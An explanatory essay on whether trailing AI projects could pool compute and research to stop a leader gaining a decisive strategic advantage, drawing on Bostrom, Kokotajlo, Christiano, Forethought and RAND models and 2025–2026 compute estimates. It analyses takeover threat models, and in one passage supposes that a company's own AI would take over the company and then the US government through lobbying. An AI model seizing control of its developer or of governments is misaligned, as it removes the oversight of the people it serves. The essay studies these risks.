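# Coalitions of AI projects and decisive strategic advantage

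## What a decisive advantage is, and what counts as a coalition

A small number of AI projects develop frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. Each project is a company, laboratory or state programme under one management. At any given time, one project leads the rest. Some writers on AI think such a lead could one day grow large enough for the leader to dominate the world, a position they call a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Others reply that the trailing projects would see this coming and combine to overtake or stop the leader. Both sides use "advantage" and "coalition" loosely, and much of their disagreement depends on what the two words mean.

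In late 2026 the leading AI laboratories are American. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, counts those three companies as the top laboratories, and Meta also competes with them. Chinese developers follow. Mateusz, in a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, judged that China was not far behind, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched an OpenAI reasoning model within weeks of its release. Smaller laboratories, such as Mistral in France, have much less money and computing power. Governments matter because they could sponsor a project or attack one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and depend on advanced chips that come largely from Taiwan. They also judge that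 China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

### The advantage and its use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a summary of that chapter for an online reading group, defines a DSA as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The level required depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Each project or state that joins a coalition therefore adds its strength to the coalition and removes it from the opposition.

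The bar for a decisive advantage is very high. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weaker, as Mateusz partly concedes, because no industrial country has much to gain there. Mateusz also asks for more than Bostrom does by requiring domination without unacceptable moral harm, a condition that a ruthless holder would not need to meet.

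Analysts disagree about whether anyone could reach such a position against nuclear-armed states. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that advanced AI could end nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or by building a missile defence without gaps. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon argues in reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

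A project can have a DSA without using it. Bostrom draws a comparison with the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb. The United States may have been able to destroy any rival's nuclear programme at the start, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured making or threatening a first strike, but it did neither. It may never have had the ability. In the discussion below Grace's summary, a commenter called Lumifer objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would have survived losing a few cities. Bostrom gives several reasons why a group of people might hold back: aversion to risk, doubt about the outcome, the cost in lives, and the members' fear that they would be the next targets. He expects these to restrain a superintelligent machine much less.

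In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines a project that could take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. This possibility offers little reassurance to anyone trailing such a project. They must decide whether to combine based on what the leader could do, because they don't yet know what it will do.

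If the holder uses its advantage, the result may be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that enough people followed and enforced. The agency may contain many different members with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

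A DSA is a position that one party has relative to others, while a singleton is a way of organising the whole world, and either can exist without the other. The holder of a DSA may choose not to create a singleton, and states could create one by treaty even when none of them is far ahead. A coalition could also be a singleton, provided its members had a way to make joint decisions and enforce them.

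### Takeoff and the size of a lead

How large a lead can grow depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes Bostrom's three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Writers also speak of a "soft" takeoff, which is gradual and spread over many projects. Kokotajlo's version is like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

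Bostrom puts the matter in a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). In the simplest case the AI does all the work on itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is a constant, k. Then

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = A·e^(t/k),

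where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth. Now put two projects on the same curve, with one of them a time L behind the other. At any moment their capabilities differ by a factor of e^(L/k). If k is twelve months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.65 times as capable as the follower. If k is one month, the same six months make it about 400 times as capable.

In six twentieth-century technology races that Bostrom tabulates, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently targeted warheads, the runner-up finished between 1 and 60 months after the winner. Such a delay would matter little in a takeoff that lasts decades, but it is longer than an entire fast takeoff.

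The moderate case is less obvious. In Bostrom's example, a project needs twelve months to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point from which the AI itself supplies most of the effort of improvement, and three more to finish. A second project starts six months after the first. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover. The leader gains a DSA even though both projects were in takeoff for the last six months.

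The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Copying narrows the gap, although Bostrom adds that a project too far behind may be unable to use what it copies. Kokotajlo disagreed with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and argued that even a soft takeoff could give one project a DSA. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called a key part of his argument flawed.

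The speed of takeoff also determines how much time the trailing projects have to combine. Nobody can negotiate a treaty, or even a merger, during a takeoff that lasts a few hours, so a coalition against a fast-moving leader would have to exist beforehand. A slow takeoff gives the trailing projects years to watch the leader and look for partners, but also time to quarrel.

### From trade to a single project

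Projects can combine more or less tightly. The table runs from the loosest form to the tightest.

| Form | What the parties share | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade | Products and services, at a price | Each party for itself |
| Licensing | The use of a finished technique or model | Each party, within the terms of the licence |
| Research consortium | Results in an agreed field, and some of the cost | A joint committee for the common work; each party for everything else |
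| Alliance with a shared project | Staff, computers and results for one joint system | A joint body, while members keep projects of their own |
| Merger | Everything | One management |
| State-run project | Whatever the state can fund or requisition | A government |

New technology is usually traded or licensed. Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, argues that a small group with an invention normally sells or leases it, because an invention is worth more the more widely people use it. Bostrom's precedents for the research consortium include the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, whose members joined mainly to share the cost. Britain and Canada worked with the United States on the atomic bomb, in an arrangement somewhere between an alliance and a state-run project with foreign help. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises the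 US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI of human-level generality.

According to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, described an outcome in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all become one firm, which is the most extreme form of combination. In another outcome, a single company uses a DSA against the others. It is the first to build AI that improves itself, and it uses the money this earns to melt everyone else's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs.

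A coalition is a group of two or more projects or states that commit to pool resources, share results or act jointly against an outsider. Most trade does not count, because buyer and seller promise each other nothing about the next discovery, and the leader can often buy from the same seller. An exclusive licence that shut the leader out would count, since the test depends more on what the parties promise than on what the contract is called.

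American AI companies have recently cooperated without forming a coalition. In September 2026, Yildirim reports, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The three also plan a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Companies can agree on safety standards while each keeps its research and computers to itself. They would become a coalition if they also bound themselves to act together against a project that ignored the standards.

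At the other end of the scale, a coalition becomes a single project when one management controls the computers, the staff and the results. A practical test is whether a member could still leave and continue its work alone. Laboratories that run a joint programme alongside their own could. If they have closed their own programmes and moved their machines to a common site, they are one project, even if they are still a coalition under the treaty.

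Kokotajlo argues that "a successful coalition can be thought of as just another project", so a coalition that beat the leader would only change which project gained the DSA. The argument has some merit but can be taken too far, and Kokotajlo is uneasy about calling the entire world economy a project with a DSA. Almost everyone takes part in the economy, whereas a few people would control even a broad coalition's AI. Bostrom separates the size of a project from the size of the group that controls it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators, but it answered to the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to the voters. Two coalitions with the same computers and scientists could differ only in how many people control them, and one might be controlled by a committee of five.

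### Overtaking, holding and blocking

People who say a coalition could deal with a runaway leader may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence for each.

They may mean that the coalition could overtake the leader, which is a question about capability. Suppose the leader has 40 units of research effort and four trailing projects have 15 each. If the four pooled their 60 units without waste, they would move faster than the leader and eventually pass it. But their lead might be small. A small lead falls far short of world domination, and the former leader would still be there.

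A stronger claim is that the coalition could go on to hold a DSA as a coalition. Mateusz quotes a proposal close to this from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, obstruct its adversaries' supply, and build a clear, if temporary, lead in AI. It would turn that lead into military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. The members would need agreement as well as capability. Grace observes that copies of one AI system might together outdo the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different parties controlled the copies. Similarly, allies with supreme combined capability would lack a decisive advantage if they could not agree on what to demand or whom to coerce.

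The most modest claim is that a coalition could stop anyone from gaining a DSA. An example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under this scheme, any state that tries to gain sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The saboteurs don't need to have better AI than their target or be able to govern anyone. They barely need a coalition, since each could act alone. Mateusz doubts that such sabotage would work against a well-guarded superpower, but it is still a smaller task than ruling the world. To stop every bid for dominance permanently, the rivals would have to watch one another as well as the leader. Together they would then already have one of the two powers by which Bostrom defines a singleton, the ability to prevent any threat to their own supremacy.

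## The argument that trailing projects could outpace a leader

A leading AI project has many rivals, and together they have more researchers, computers and money than it does. Many people conclude that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Step by step, their argument runs like this:

1. No single project makes discoveries faster than all the others combined.
2. The others can combine their results.
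3. Once they do, they advance faster than the leader.
4. They will do so if the leader threatens to gain a DSA.
5. Therefore no single project gains a DSA.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a group that moves faster than the leader may still catch up too late. Suppose the leader makes 40 discoveries a year and is 60 discoveries ahead when its rivals unite. If the rivals together make 60 a year, they gain 20 a year on the leader and catch up after three years. If the leader needs only two more years to reach a DSA, it will get there first. The argument therefore works only if the head start is small or the rivals unite early.

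Most supporters of this argument expect the leader to have only a small head start. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI before anybody builds human-level AI. The worse version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as with human-level AI. The first project to reach human-level AI would then face rivals with AI nearly as good. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of working notes, guesses that Christiano also thinks the runners-up could fight back fairly well and would soon reach the leader's present capability, though the leader would have advanced further by then.

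Kokotajlo had heard people make this argument several times, often citing Christiano, and wrote *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* in August 2019 to attack it. In his paraphrase, its proponents expect continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. Some rivals would always be only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions would offset its advantage. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of an Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still put the chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

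### How far ahead is far enough

Kokotajlo estimated the lead that a DSA requires by applying chess's Elo ratings to countries at war. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that, at several moments in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer aircraft would be limited only by their ammunition.

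A 30-year lead would thus have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage in the industrial age, although nobody had a lead that long. If technology advances 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it advances 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

Commenters on the post disputed the 30-year figure. One doubted that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, could conquer even western Europe, because its tanks would run out of fuel and the industry of 1910 could not produce enough to replace it. The same commenter pointed out that the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan, where most weapons were left over from the war with the Soviet Union, but still failed politically.

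Another commenter observed that Kokotajlo had taken his figure from the largest countries, each already a sizeable part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one part in 100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than that fraction of the region's income and ruled it three years later. On this view, income is a poor measure of who can conquer whom. That may be right, but it also makes the 30-year figure harder to trust, because that figure too measures only one kind of advantage. Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian, offered the figure as a guess.

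### Hoarding and trade

Kokotajlo then used a toy model to explain how a project could get so far ahead without making discoveries faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. It can use all published discoveries and its own hoarded ones, but not those hoarded by other projects.

Suppose there are 100 public discoveries and ten projects. The leader has hoarded 20 more discoveries, and each of the other nine has hoarded a different 10. Together the nine have 190 discoveries to the leader's 120, but each can use only 110. The leader stays ahead as long as it adds to its hoard faster than any one rival does. The rivals' combined rate of discovery matters only if they share their hoards with one another, which would give each of them 190 discoveries.

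Kokotajlo foresaw that objection and replied that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to run than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few gifted people talking face to face. In the comments, he conceded that the second through tenth projects could unite and decisively beat the first, but he thought this would be as unusual as it is among nation-states. He expected projects to form two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. He also thought that a coalition would have to put a few people in charge to keep its results from the leading project.

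His forecast of several equal coalitions supports his opponents' case more than he seems to have noticed. If two or three blocs are about equally strong, none of them has a DSA, so the leader fails to get one even though its rivals never united. The forecast favours the leader only if the leader belongs to one of the blocs and makes that bloc much stronger than the others.

Christiano, replying in the comments, asked why a coalition would be hard to form. He expected one to look, by default, much like the existing world economy, except that workers would receive a smaller share of income. Companies constantly pay to use one another's private discoveries. In the example above, nine projects that sold one another access to their private discoveries could each use 190 discoveries without signing a treaty. The leader could buy access too, but if it sold nothing, it would have less money for purchases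 and research.

Christiano also doubted that a few gifted people drive progress in AI. He thought that computing power, energy, data and other software mattered more, and that their importance would grow. A project has to buy these from the rest of the economy, so one that sells valuable technology can afford more of them and grow faster. He granted that if a few gifted people did drive progress, a well-coordinated cartel of them could have a decisive strategic advantage.

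Kokotajlo answered that a hoarder needs only enough money for a few years. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had not yet made a profit at the time and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He argued that investors who believed a company was close to human-level AI would surely pay for a few years of secrecy. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted this because if AI research were making the economy grow that fast, the world might be spending a tenth of its output on such research, and not even Google could pay its share without seeking early profits. Kokotajlo came to agree that rapid growth makes it expensive to delay profits. In an economy that doubles every year, a fund that doesn't grow loses seven-eighths of its relative size in three years. A hoarder's lead would then shrink along with its relative funding.

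Two ways around this came up in the discussion. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole economy and give the money to a project that shares nothing it develops. The project's funds would rise with the AI industry, and its competitors could not outgrow it because their taxes would fund it. Wei Dai suggested that a project could sell its services without revealing its methods, much as Google lets anyone use its search engine but doesn't publish its search algorithms. An AI company could rent out its systems and forbid customers to use them for AI research.

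Wei Dai's suggestion helps Kokotajlo's case more than any argument about patient investors. Christiano objected that a leader that refuses to sell would run short of money. But he assumed that ordinary companies keep their technology private and charge others to use it. A leader that did the same would earn income from trade and still keep its secrets. Its customers would be able to use a discovery without learning how to make the next one, although they would learn something. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The announcement alone, with a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy.

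### Companies and major powers

Although Christiano doubted that a company could gain a DSA, he agreed, in a remark that Kokotajlo later quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as growth accelerated.

Christiano argued that in an economy that runs on AI, a large part of all spending goes on computers, so a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would itself account for a large part of the economy. He thought such a project would be better described as a "coalition of states". A much smaller project could win only if large projects were vastly more efficient than small ones. But then it would be strange for the market to have left so much of the world's computing power scattered among small projects, and anyone who predicts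 this should explain why it would happen.

Christiano added that a company with far better technology could take over the world simply by selling products. Kokotajlo thought someone would nationalise, tax or copy the company first.

Forethought works out how large a share a country would need. In the essay's model, a country's growth depends on its own output, because output pays for AI labour and AI labour produces more output. If output starts at Y₀ and k measures the strength of this loop, then at time t it is

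Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

A country on this curve grows faster the larger its economy is. In the formula, its output becomes infinite at a definite date, which comes sooner for a larger economy. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gets the technology at once and the others trade as one bloc, US output will have grown by only 50% when the bloc's output becomes infinite. A country that started with more than half of world output would reach infinite output before the rest of the world did.

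The formula therefore supports the claim that combined rivals advance faster, but only if the leader has less than half the total. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so the group best placed to outgrow the world may be a coalition that includes the leader. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, doubts that any country could outgrow the world without a large effort to stop others copying its technology.

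This would be much harder for a single company. It would need to monopolize frontier AI and then, before losing that monopoly, acquire more factories and machines than the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, the company buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. It succeeds only if its capital doubles every month, to $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AI reaches human level. He later judged monthly doubling more plausible because he thought rapid software improvement would have made the AI far more capable by then. He still considers it unlikely that a company would overtake the rest of the world this way.

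### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew an important part of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had measured the leader's advantage in hoarded ideas and then treated it as an advantage in time. He wrote that none of the many comments had caught this mistake.

A lead measured in ideas can be converted into a lead measured in time. If the leader has G ideas that a rival lacks, and the rival gains R ideas a year, the rival needs about G/R years to reach the leader's present position. A lead of 10 ideas therefore amounts to a year if every project gains 10 ideas a year, but only about five weeks if every project gains 100.

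For the review, Kokotajlo changed the toy model so that a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If all projects hoard everything, G and R grow together and the lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

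A lead in time is harder to keep if most ideas are public. Suppose the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from published work. In Kokotajlo's comparison, this is like a strong wind supplying 90% of the acceleration of both cars. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

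An example with invented numbers illustrates how much is lost. Suppose the leader starts 10 ideas ahead and initially gains 10 ideas a year, and its pace rises steadily over five years to 10 or 100 times that level. It hoards everything it discovers, while its rival gets only the public ideas. By Kokotajlo's standard, a DSA requires 300 ideas, or 30 years' worth at the original pace.

| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds itself | Pace after five years | Lead in ideas | Time the rival needs to make up the lead |
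|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times faster | 30 | 4 months |
| 10% | 100 times faster | 118 | 7 weeks |
| 30% | 10 times faster | 69 | 12 months |
| 30% | 100 times faster | 332 | 6 months |

At the start, the rival would have needed 13 to 17 months. In every row, the leader's advantage has grown measured in ideas but shrunk measured in time. Only the last row passes 300. So a DSA remains possible in a soft takeoff, but only if the leader does a very large share of the research and the takeoff is at the fast end of Christiano's range. The table also overstates the leader's advantage because it assumes the rival has no private discoveries.

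A commenter on the review asked whether a decisive strategic advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might. On his assumptions, a three-year lead at 10 times the original pace and a 0.3-year lead at 100 times the original pace are both leads of 300 ideas.

A more serious problem is that ideas are not interchangeable. Another commenter noted that each new line of research begins with easy discoveries and then slows down, so different projects will surge ahead in different fields. One of them might gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability without having a large lead overall.

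### What remained of the case for a single leader

In the review, Kokotajlo still thought a DSA was possible in a soft takeoff. He held that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common, and that such a lead would probably be enough if the takeoff were sufficiently fast. But he had lost his reason for expecting the leader to keep its lead. He listed some forces that might lengthen it. A company known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, and it can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. If its product improves with the number of users, popularity also helps. He thought these forces would have to be very strong to offset an automatic loss of the kind shown in the table.

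He gave two further reasons. One was that takeoff could be unevenly distributed, with a single company doing, say, 30% of the strategically relevant research. He thought that having this share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a DSA. The table suggests he was right only for very fast takeoffs, at least if the company starts about a year ahead. A longer initial lead would make a DSA easier to achieve.

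His other reason concerns Christiano's distinction between companies and major powers. Kokotajlo wrote that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism, using advanced technology, rather than going to war with it. The company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first. If that can happen, the concession that a major power could gain a DSA also applies to some companies. Rivals would also have to recognise the threat while it still looked like ordinary politics.

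By 2025 Kokotajlo had a stronger argument, which he made to Davidson in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The toy model assumes that every project can use a public idea immediately, but Kokotajlo argued that people copy at a human pace. If a leader's AI sped up its research a hundredfold, human engineers abroad would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Trailing projects would therefore gain much less from new ideas than the leader would.

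Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because the followers would have AI too. The disagreement then narrowed to how far behind the followers' AI would be. In a takeoff as fast as the one in the *AI 2027* scenario, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead might be worth having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He accepted that copying could then be too slow. He thought other countries would have time to catch up in a slower takeoff, or if competing American companies sold their best AI abroad.

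Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examines the same question with a more detailed model. It follows a leading and a trailing bloc and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in the use of AI across the economy, and in hardware. Once the initial head start has ended, the technology gap x changes at the rate

dx/dt = λx + βz,

where z is the gap in the use of AI and β measures how much a bloc learns from using it. If λ is negative, copying wears the technology gap down; at −0.14 it would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λ is positive, the gap feeds itself, because better AI helps to build better AI.

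Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different numbers. The trailing bloc caught up in about 20% of runs. In the others, the leader's advantage reinforced itself, and in many of these the leader's income reached 100 times the trailing bloc's within 20 years. λ was positive in about 96% of these extreme outcomes. The length of the initial head start had little effect on whether the blocs converged, though a longer one produced more extreme gaps.

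These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in more than 60% of draws, and because the model leaves out the formation of alliances. The model is more useful for studying timing. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one when λ was negative, but in only 12% when λ was positive. Rivals who wait for an obvious threat before acting may therefore be in time against a leader that grows by investing its profits, but they will usually be too late against one whose AI improves itself.

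### Which premises survive

The claim that no single project makes discoveries faster than all the others combined holds up well for companies in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo designed his argument to work even if the claim is true. His correction made the claim more important, because a leader that does only a small share of the world's research loses time as general progress speeds up. The claim is less certain for a major power or a group of allies, and it could fail for a company whose AI begins to improve itself before anyone else's does.

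There is only partial support for the claim that the trailing projects can combine their results. Trade lets them use one another's discoveries, but often without the methods behind them, and the leader can buy the same things unless they exclude it. Whether they would then advance faster than the leader depends on how efficiently they can pool their efforts, since 60 units of research split among four laboratories may achieve less than 60 units in one.

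The weakest premise is that the trailing projects will unite if the leader threatens them. Kokotajlo doubted this by analogy with nation-states, and Christiano thought the ordinary market would make a deliberate alliance unnecessary. The market may be enough to keep rivals close to a leader that also trades its methods. If the leader sells its services but not its methods, rivals would need a further agreement, and neither writer gave much evidence about whether they could reach one.

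## How much trailing projects would gain by pooling

Whether trailing projects could combine and outpace the leader depends partly on how their resources compare, and computing capacity is the resource outsiders can estimate best. AI developers use large fleets of specialised chips to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures these fleets in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for December 2025.

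| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The four developers behind OpenAI have 4,384,000 H100-equivalents between them, about 2.5 times OpenAI's capacity.

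That ratio is uncertain because it is unclear how the projects rank. Google and Meta divide their chips among AI research, advertising and other uses, and Epoch AI can only guess at the split. If DeepMind's true capacity were at the top of its estimated range and the others were at their medians, DeepMind would lead, and the other four combined would have only 1.8 times its capacity.

### Newer figures and smaller projects

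Most figures for 2026 are in gigawatts of electrical power or in dollars. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In a memo to investors described by Quartz (2026), it put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and predicted that Anthropic would reach seven or eight by the end of 2027, well behind OpenAI, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) gives Anthropic 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each company by the end of 2026, which would make them about equal. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing faster, at about four times a year against OpenAI's three.

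Projects outside the top five would add much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies combined own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. That is about a million H100-equivalents, less than Anthropic alone uses, although the figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller American laboratory, has an agreement with Nvidia for at least one gigawatt of chips from early 2027, but FutureSearch slightly lowered its estimate of the laboratory's future capacity because of doubts about financing.

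Adding every Chinese-owned chip to those of the second to fifth developers would raise the coalition's capacity from 2.5 to 3.1 times OpenAI's. Google alone could add more than that. It owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which DeepMind probably uses less than half. But Google would have to take the extra chips from its advertising business and its cloud customers, one of which is Anthropic.

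### Why 2.5 times the computing gives less than 2.5 times the speed

Separate laboratories duplicate much of one another's work, because each has to find out for itself which data help and which changes to a model are worth keeping. If they pool their efforts, they can cancel the duplicate experiments and use the chips for new ones. But researchers usually test their most promising ideas first, so the extra experiments will tend to yield less. Some experiments also can't be designed until the results of earlier ones are in. A laboratory with four times as many chips can run more experiments while it waits for those results, but it may not get them any sooner.

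The projects also use different chips. OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia chips, and Google uses mainly its own TPUs. Epoch AI judges in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet in late 2025. Engineers have to adapt software written for one type before it runs well on another. Anthropic needed years to build a system that moves work freely among all three types, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao. A coalition could avoid most of this trouble if each member ran experiments on its own machines and shared the results. But the members would still have separate software, and a change that improves one member's model may not help another's.

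AI companies also use much of their computing to serve customers. OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between customers and research in 2025. Anthropic keeps more for research. Of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A company that stopped serving customers would lose the income that pays for its chips.

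Reserving capacity for customers doesn't necessarily weaken a coalition relative to the leader, because the leader has customers too. If all five developers reserve half their capacity, the trailing four still have 2.5 times the leader's research capacity. The ratio falls only if the members hold back a larger share than the leader does. They might well, since each would want to keep its own research going in case the coalition broke up.

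Finally, merging research programmes takes time. The members must agree on common software, connect their systems and decide whose model to build on. Until they finish, they may work more slowly than they did apart.

### The catch-up calculation

A simple formula for diminishing returns is

speed = input^λ,

where "input" is the coalition's research input divided by the leader's, and "speed" is its rate of progress divided by the leader's. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Sytsma's model of competing blocs.) If λ is 1, a coalition with 2.5 times the input moves 2.5 times as fast. If λ is 0, the extra input is useless. Economists use the same exponent in models of growth, where they describe a value below 1 as "stepping on toes": researchers who work in parallel repeat one another's discoveries. They have no agreed value for it.

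Recent work on AI companies offers some clues. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that Ryan Greenblatt set out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In this model, progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45,

where labour includes work that AI does. A coalition with 2.5 times the leader's computing but no more labour would move about 1.5 times as fast. With 2.5 times as much of both, it would move 2.5 times as fast, because the exponents sum to 1. But the model describes a single company and includes no penalty for combining four.

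Other estimates concern labour alone. A note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains a guess that AI research and development would go twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. This implies an exponent of about 0.55, the same as Greenblatt's. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast, overall progress speeds up only about 1.15 times. This implies an exponent of about 0.3, though engineering is only part of the work. These are informed guesses, and none is about laboratories that merge. A λ of 0.5 is a round number within their range.

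With λ = 0.5, a coalition that has 2.5 times the leader's computing power progresses √2.5, or about 1.58, times as fast. Each month it catches up by 0.58 months of the leader's progress, so it closes a six-month lead in 6 ÷ 0.58, or about ten, months. If the members commit only half their computing power while the leader uses all of its own, the coalition has 1.25 times the leader's computing power, progresses 1.12 times as fast, and needs about four years.

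| λ | Speed with all capacity | Time to close a six-month lead | Speed with half the capacity | Time to close a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 19 months | 1.07 | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 10 months | 1.12 | 4 years |
| 0.7 | 1.91 | 7 months | 1.17 | 3 years |
| 1 | 2.52 | 4 months | 1.26 | 2 years |

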